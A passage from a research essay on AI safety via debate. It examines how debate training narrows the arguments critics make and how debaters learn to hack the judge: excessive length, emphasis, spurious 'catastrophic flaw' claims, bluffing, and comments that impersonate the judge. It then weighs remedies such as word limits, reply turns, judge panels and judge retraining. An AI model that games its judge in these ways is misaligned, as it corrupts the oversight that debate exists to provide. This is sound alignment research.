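The mix would also leave out good arguments that aren't needed to avoid exploitation. If the flood objection does slightly better than the monument objection against every proposer, the mix gives the monument objection no weight. Unlike response oracles, which keep strategies that counter one another, quality-diversity search can keep a strategy just because it is different and good enough.

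### Separate runs can reach the same strategy

Training several debaters with different random seeds and using them as each other's opponents may be easier. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) studies such groups in cooperative games, where an agent has to work with partners it has never met. These agents control moving characters and don't debate, but the experiments test whether separate training runs produce different strategies.

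Teiletche and colleagues studied a game in which two players score by meeting at any of four equally good landmarks. They trained five groups of four policies, using self-play to train each policy to meet a copy of itself. The groups covered 2.8 landmarks on average. Only one group covered all four, and in another group every policy preferred the same landmark.

They call this mode collapse, but chance explains the result about as well. If four policies each picked a landmark independently and at random, they would cover an average of 4 × (1 − (3/4)⁴), or about 2.7 landmarks. The individual policies were narrow, since most went to one landmark nearly every time, but the separate runs don't appear to have favored the same landmark. Nothing stopped them from duplicating each other, and with random choices a group would need 16 policies for a 95% chance of covering all four landmarks.

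The other example, from a game called Overcooked in which two cooks make and serve soup, is stronger evidence of a shared tendency. All 20 self-play policies mostly handled onions. On average, 80% of their recorded actions were fetching onions or putting them in the pot, and only 3% were scooping soup. Debaters may be more like these cooks than like the players choosing landmarks, because separate debate runs usually start from the same language model and use the same judge, even when their random seeds differ.

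Adding earlier checkpoints to the group didn't help. Teiletche and colleagues found that the checkpoints followed the same strategies as the final policies and differed only in skill. The table shows how well a cook did with four unfamiliar partners after training with each kind of group.

| Partners during training in Overcooked | Average reward | Reward with the worst partner |
|---|---|---|
| Separate self-play runs | 63 | 0 |
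| The same runs plus earlier checkpoints | 41 | 0 |
| Partners with an entropy bonus for the group | 34 | 2 |
| Partners rewarded for incompatible habits | 86 | 11 |
| PopGen | 121 | 31 |

The results varied greatly between runs. The standard deviation of PopGen's worst-partner reward was 45, larger than the reward itself. However, PopGen had the highest average in all four games.

PopGen creates partners from written descriptions. A language model proposes many ways to play, such as specialising in carrying onions to the pot, and then selects the best. The same model turns each description into a program and checks records of play to see whether the program behaves as described. If it doesn't, a second model suggests changes and the first rewrites the program.

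The check was important because, even after revision, the programs followed their descriptions in only 66% of the observed games on average. When the researchers instead used each description to write a reward and trained an agent on it, the figure was 43%. A debate version might describe one critic that checks every number and another that looks for people a plan would harm. It would also have to check their speeches, because two critics with different descriptions can still raise the same objection.

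The group could be small. In a separate Overcooked test with a fixed training budget, cooks trained with one or two distinct partners failed completely with at least one unfamiliar partner. Those trained with three or more did much better, and the measured diversity levelled off at about four partners. The right number for debate would depend on how many strong arguments a question has.

### Whether the critic has to be trained

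PopGen's partners stay fixed while the cook learns. If fixed opponents were enough in debate too, researchers could write or select a varied group of critics without training them, which would remove one source of narrowing. The evidence on whether fixed opponents are enough is mixed.

Arcadia Alignment used its training-free best-of-n method to test how much an optimised critic adds. The researchers simulated a stronger critic by giving more weight to critiques that lowered the judge's score for a solution, and a stronger proposer by giving more weight to solutions that kept a high score after criticism. They then checked whether the selected solutions were correct.

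The example below has one correct and one incorrect solution, each with three critiques.

| | Judge's scores after the three critiques | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| Incorrect solution | 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.4 |

The incorrect solution wins with an ordinary critic because it has the higher average score, but it loses with the strongest critic because one critique found its mistake. Optimising the critic helps when critiques that find real mistakes are rare but convincing. It hurts when the most convincing critique is a false attack on a correct solution.

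The main experiment used 28 programming questions, visual puzzles and formal proofs that the proposer had solved in more than 5% but no more than 60% of trial attempts. On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made the solutions more convincing but less accurate. Adding an ordinary critic corrected this. Strengthening the critic did not significantly change overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. The result was similar with other debaters and judges, and with 30 randomly chosen questions.

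The results varied by question. A stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming questions, usually because it could calculate an input that made the program fail. On another question, even the strongest critic couldn't find a real failing input, and selecting its most damaging critiques lowered accuracy.

This null result doesn't rule out a small benefit. Choosing only the strongest critiques leaves fewer examples to average over, so the estimates become less precise as the critic gets stronger. The critics also had no private reasoning, and they sometimes listed several false flaws before a real one, by which time the judge may have stopped trusting them. Training a critic that can reason privately before it answers might help more.

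Preliminary training runs by Kenton and colleagues suggest the opposite, since debate did no better than the single-player baseline when they froze the critic. They report this in a single sentence without figures, so it isn't strong evidence either.

Both results could be right, because training can change the proposer much more than selection can. Suppose a judge-hacking tactic appears in one solution in a thousand. Choosing the best of ten can make it at most ten times as common, or about one in a hundred, and a fixed critic may cope with that. Training repeats the selection over many updates. In the single-player runs of Kenton and colleagues, training spread comments impersonating the judge or the critic to nearly every solution. A critic that never learns may fail against tactics that were rare when it was chosen.

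The number of critiques may also matter. Arcadia Alignment could average the judge's scores over dozens of critiques of the same solution, and its follow-up analysis found that this had a large effect. In Kenton and colleagues' main runs, each new solution received one critique. If the preliminary runs worked the same way, the frozen critic may have looked weak partly because a single critique is a noisy test. Several frozen critics with different specialities could reduce that noise and cover more kinds of mistakes.

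Some evidence suggests that training both sides also helps preserve variety. In safety training, *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) found that an attacking model trained alone settled into a few patterns, while one trained together with a defender stayed more varied. But that result concerns the side being trained. A frozen critic can't become narrower because its weights don't change, but the proposer can learn which objections it never raises. Adding new critics to the pool from time to time would make this harder, and keeping the old ones would preserve their objections.

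Arcadia Alignment's method treats each question separately, so it cannot test how well such a pool would work over a long run. A fixed critic would be most vulnerable to tactics that spread from one question to the next.

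## Changing the judge and the rules of the debate

A tactic can spread from one question to the next because the same judge rewards it on every question. Developers can therefore try to change the judge or the rules that determine what the judge reads.

Suppose the flood objection beats the others only because it cites a measured height, and the judge overrates any argument that includes a number. With win rates of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.65 and a KL penalty of β = 0.01, the critic raises the flood in over 99% of debates, and its effective number of arguments is 1.03. Now suppose the judge doesn't have that bias, and all three objections win 60% of the time. The critic then does best by keeping its starting shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its effective number of arguments rises to 2.8 without any reward for diversity.

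This is an inference, because the experiments with word limits, extra turns and panels of judges measured accuracy, not the variety of arguments. If the flood objection still wins more often before a fair judge, the critic will still converge on it, as it should. The correction needs to come early, because a critic that has stopped mentioning the school road may never learn that this objection now wins.

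### How far presentation sways people

Human judges have such biases too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story. Language models wrote both sides, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had a model rewrite one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, exploit an early framing or contain logical fallacies.

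On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for single tactics ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant by itself. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so part of their effect may have been deserved.

Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that moved at least one of six model judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it. The 8.6-point advantage therefore comes from tactics selected because they swayed judges, but debate training selects tactics in much the same way. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.05, an advantage of that size would multiply a tactic's frequency relative to its alternatives by 5.6.

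### Word limits

Debate training has exposed a bias toward length more clearly than any other. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, a wordy critic won almost every debate, so they told the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced its reward in proportion to any excess. This limit applied to critiques and replies but not to the proposer's solution. The limit stopped the critic from dominating, and the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer than in the single-player baseline.

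The limit removed one tactic without correcting the judge, so other tactics could replace it. At 150 words the critic relied more on emphasis and occasionally dominated again, although the proposer's accuracy held steady. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

They also acknowledge that a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle error. A limit could therefore narrow the range of arguments as well as tactics. A debater can say "The deck lies below the flood mark" in seven words, but needs several sentences to explain that the new bridge would bring lorries past the school and that the village would then have to pay for a crossing. Under a 50-word limit, the flood objection has an advantage unrelated to its merits.

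Developers could instead estimate how much the judge's votes rise with length among critiques that make the same point, and subtract that amount from the reward. This would still allow long explanations, but the estimate would have to stay accurate for critiques the model writes later in training.

Restricting the format of a model's answers can also make them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues had the single-player proposer write its solution in numbered steps of limited length. Its accuracy peaked lower than the ordinary baseline's and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format distracted the model from the mathematics.

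### Extra turns

Extra turns seem to help some judges more than others. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from debates without training, for the model pairings where the critic had helped, verdicts stayed the same in 94% to 99% of cases. They caution that rebuttals might still be useful during training, which they did not study.

Kenton and colleagues trained with an extra turn in which the proposer answered the critique. This brought no advantage in preliminary runs with their usual judge. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, both the judge's reliability and the proposer's accuracy were highest in debates with a reply, lower in debates without one, and lowest in the single-player baseline.

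The reply raised the proposer's accuracy almost to the level that the usual judge had achieved without a reply. The weakened judge started out less reliable, but with the extra turn its reliability declined about as fast as the usual judge's did in two-turn debates. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level.

Letting the proposer reply could also preserve variety by lowering the win rate of claims that are easy to answer. Suppose the critic falsely claims that the bridge plans omit the foundations. The claim wins 80% of debates if the proposer can't reply, but only 30% if the proposer can point to the right page. The flood objection wins 70% either way, because the deck really is too low. Training without replies therefore favours the false claim, which the critic can make against any plan. Allowing a reply shifts training towards the flood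 objection, which is specific to this plan. In practice this only partly worked, since the critic facing the weakened judge continued to bluff.

Who gets the last word may also matter. It went to the proposer here but to the critic in the longer version of the Qwen run. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the effect, but a turn is more likely to help if it goes to the side that otherwise couldn't answer.

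### Two proposals, or a proposal and a critic

Before settling on a proposer and a critic, the team behind the Qwen run tried debates between two proposals. Without assigned positions, both debaters often wrote essentially the same solution, then agreed if the rules allowed it or argued about minor details. Having one debater criticise the other's proposal forces them to disagree, but it doesn't make the disagreement varied. The critic in the Qwen run condemned every solution in much the same way.

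The team suggested two rule changes but had not yet tested them. The critic could lose a large part of its reward whenever the proposer shows that a critique is spurious, and both debaters could write their final statements at the same time.

The penalty's effect would depend on how well the judge recognises spurious critiques. Suppose a quibble wins one vote in eight, for an expected reward of 0.125, and the penalty is 0.5. The quibble's expected reward becomes negative once the judge identifies it as spurious more than a quarter of the time. But if the judge wrongly calls a valid objection spurious in 20% of debates, the penalty lowers that objection's expected reward by 0.1. Unusual objections may be the easiest to misjudge, so the penalty could remove some of the variety it was meant to protect.

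Having both debaters write each round at the same time is easier to arrange. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, because earlier research had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. This removes the advantage of speaking last, but neither side can answer the other's final statement, so a bluff in that statement still goes unchallenged.

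Another rule lets the debate end in a draw, so that a critic facing a correct solution doesn't have to invent a flaw. Kenton and colleagues tried this in preliminary runs and found it no better than the single-player baseline, and possibly worse, though they give no figures.

### The question put to the judge

The question the judge has to answer also determines which arguments can win. Kenton and colleagues asked the judge whether the proposer's final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. A critic that finds a broken step hasn't shown that the answer is wrong, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself. Kenton and colleagues note that this is harder than confirming a single error.

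In the Qwen run, the judge assessed the proposal as a whole, and the critic complained that solutions fell short of a complete proof. The critic could say this about many correct solutions, especially since the model had little space to write. A judge asked only about the final answer would have had less reason to accept the complaint.

A drawback of a narrow question is that it excludes some objections. If the village council asks only whether the steel bridge will stand, the critic's objections about the school road and the monument are irrelevant, however well argued. All three objections count if the council asks whether to build the bridge.

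### Judges that check what the critic claims

Some judges only summarise a critic's claims instead of testing them. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped a weaker judge only if the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself.

They measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by always giving the same verdict. The table shows the gain over the single-player baseline and how often judges that reached the right verdict had done their own checking.

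| Debater / judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1, in points | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

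In the two pairings without a clear gain, the judges checked less once they had a critic. Those critics were also no better than the judges at classifying solutions, so the judges had little to learn from them. The debating models in all five pairings were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that ability alone wasn't enough to produce a clear gain.

The gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain. Elasky and colleagues also warn that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The three pairings that benefited used the most capable models, and each pairing met either both conditions or neither, so the experiment can't show which condition matters more.

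A judge that checks arguments probably also keeps them more varied than one that summarises them. When a judge checks, it can reward an input that makes a particular program fail, and the critic will need a different input for the next program. A judge that summarises rewards whatever sounds damaging, so the critic can use the same words about every program. Developers could test for this before training by giving the judge real and invented errors in equally emphatic language. If both win equally often, training will do little to favour the real ones.

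A more capable judge is therefore worth trying, but in the Qwen run it only slowed the spread of harsh and baseless critiques.

### Several judges

A panel can reduce a bias that its members don't share. Suppose one judge overrates numbers, another emotional appeals and a third appeals to authority, each by nine percentage points. The panel's average score then overrates each tactic by three points, so none has an advantage over the other two. If all three judges overrate numbers by nine points, the average score still overrates numbers by nine points.

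Voudouris, Witte and Akata make a theoretical case for juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). As Carro and colleagues summarise it, systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury may reduce that risk. A jury whose members share a bias would still make the same errors.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small models as judges of whether answers are correct, reports that the best three-judge panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. Under the formula for averaging correlated answers, three judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent judges.

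*RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) shows that one corrupted judge can bias ordinary polling of several judges without limit, and proposes a more robust way to combine their scores. In debate training, a judge's score usually stays between 0 and 1, which limits the damage, but small differences still matter. If two judges give a critique 0.6 and a third gives it 1.0, the mean is 0.73 and the median is 0.6.

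Carro and colleagues tested panels of judges on debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. The study involved no training. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. The human judges among them already held that belief, while the model judges in the panel experiments were given it in their instructions.

| Panel | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
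|---|---|---|---|
| People, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | none |
| People, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | none |
| People, discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Three copies of one model, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | none |
| Seven copies of one model, discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven judges from different models, discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Voting helped human judges most. Single human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, and groups gained a few points more. Carro and colleagues calculated the group votes from individual verdicts they had already collected. Voting among copies of one model brought no significant gain, and seven judges did no better than three.

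Discussion helped only the diverse panels. About half of their improvement made up for accuracy the judges had lost while reading the debate, and their final accuracy was three points above where it started. The diverse judges also had different personas, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting with diverse panels, and that combination might be the most useful for training.

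Discussion can also make judges conform. In panels of seven copies of one model, minority judges with the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it 8.6% of the time. In diverse panels, minority judges gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8% of the time. Requiring a consensus among three copies lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

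Averaging the judges' independent votes is probably the best way to keep arguments varied. If an objection about the lost monument persuades one judge in three, the debater gets a third of the reward. The debater would get nothing for it under majority voting, and probably nothing if the judges were forced to reach a consensus.

A panel's average score still ranks the arguments. Suppose the flood and monument objections win 80% and 55% of the time before one judge, and 76% and 75% before another. Averaging the two judges narrows the gap from the first judge's 25 points to 13. With β = 0.05, training would then multiply the ratio of the flood objection's share to the monument objection's by about 13 instead of 148. The critic would drop the monument objection more slowly, but the average wouldn't reward the critic for keeping both.

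None of these panels judged debaters trained to persuade them. Training would favour any tactic that works on most of the judges, so a panel that does well on ordinary debates could still fail against a trained debater.

### Retraining the judge

If the judges' weights never change during training, debaters can keep exploiting any bias the judges share. Zhou found that in self-play without debate, a judge's pass rate on school mathematics problems rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while true accuracy stayed at 0.20. Retraining the judge on questions with known answers could correct such errors as they appear.

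*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early version of this idea, tested with models based on Claude 2. The judge read one argument for each of two answers to a question about a story it couldn't see. Reinforcement learning trained the debater to persuade the judge, and supervised learning trained the judge to pick the correct answer.

The judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% after 50 training steps. A comparison judge trained on the same questions without the arguments stayed at about 67%, so the improvement came from reading arguments better rather than from learning to guess. But judges were no more accurate when both debaters were stronger, contrary to what supporters of debate would hope.

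The amount of quoted text stayed roughly constant in this run, whereas it nearly doubled when Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters with a frozen judge on a similar task. Retraining the judge might have weakened the reward for quoting more, but the models and prompts also differed. The update doesn't measure how varied the arguments were.

The three later training runs (Arnesen et al., Kenton et al. and the Qwen run) all kept their judges frozen, so they can't show whether retraining the judge would have preserved more variety. Retraining could also replace collapse with cycling. Once the judge learns to discount numbers, the debater may switch to emotional appeals, then return to numbers when the judge no longer discounts them. Keeping old debates in the judge's training data should make this less likely.

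Retraining the judge also requires correct answers, which are missing in the cases where oversight matters most. The 2023 update proposes training the judge on tasks with known answers, then freezing it when the debater moves to a new task. The debater would again face a fixed judge it could exploit, though perhaps a better one.

### A judge that sees earlier debates

Another option is to leave the judge's weights unchanged and give it a record of earlier debates. The judges in those three later runs read each debate separately, so the runs didn't test this idea.

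Such a record could show that a tactic is uninformative. Suppose half of a proposer's solutions are wrong, and the critic claims a catastrophic flaw in 95% of debates. Even if the critic makes the claim about every wrong solution, only about 53% (0.50/0.95) of the solutions it makes the claim about are wrong. The judge can work this out from a reasonable estimate of how many solutions were wrong, without knowing which ones. If the critic made the claim in only 55% of debates, that share could be as high as 91%. A judge that used this information would give the critic a reason to save the claim for real flaws and find more specific objections elsewhere.

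The judge could also mark down arguments that come up often. Suppose each objection's win rate falls by 0.3 times its recent share of the debates. Without a KL penalty, the school, flood and monument objections would settle at shares of 0.17, 0.50 and 0.33, where each wins 55% of the time. But this would also penalise the flood objection for being familiar, even when the deck is below the flood mark. A record of tactics avoids that problem, provided it groups them by function, so that "fatal defect" and "catastrophic flaw" count as the same tactic.
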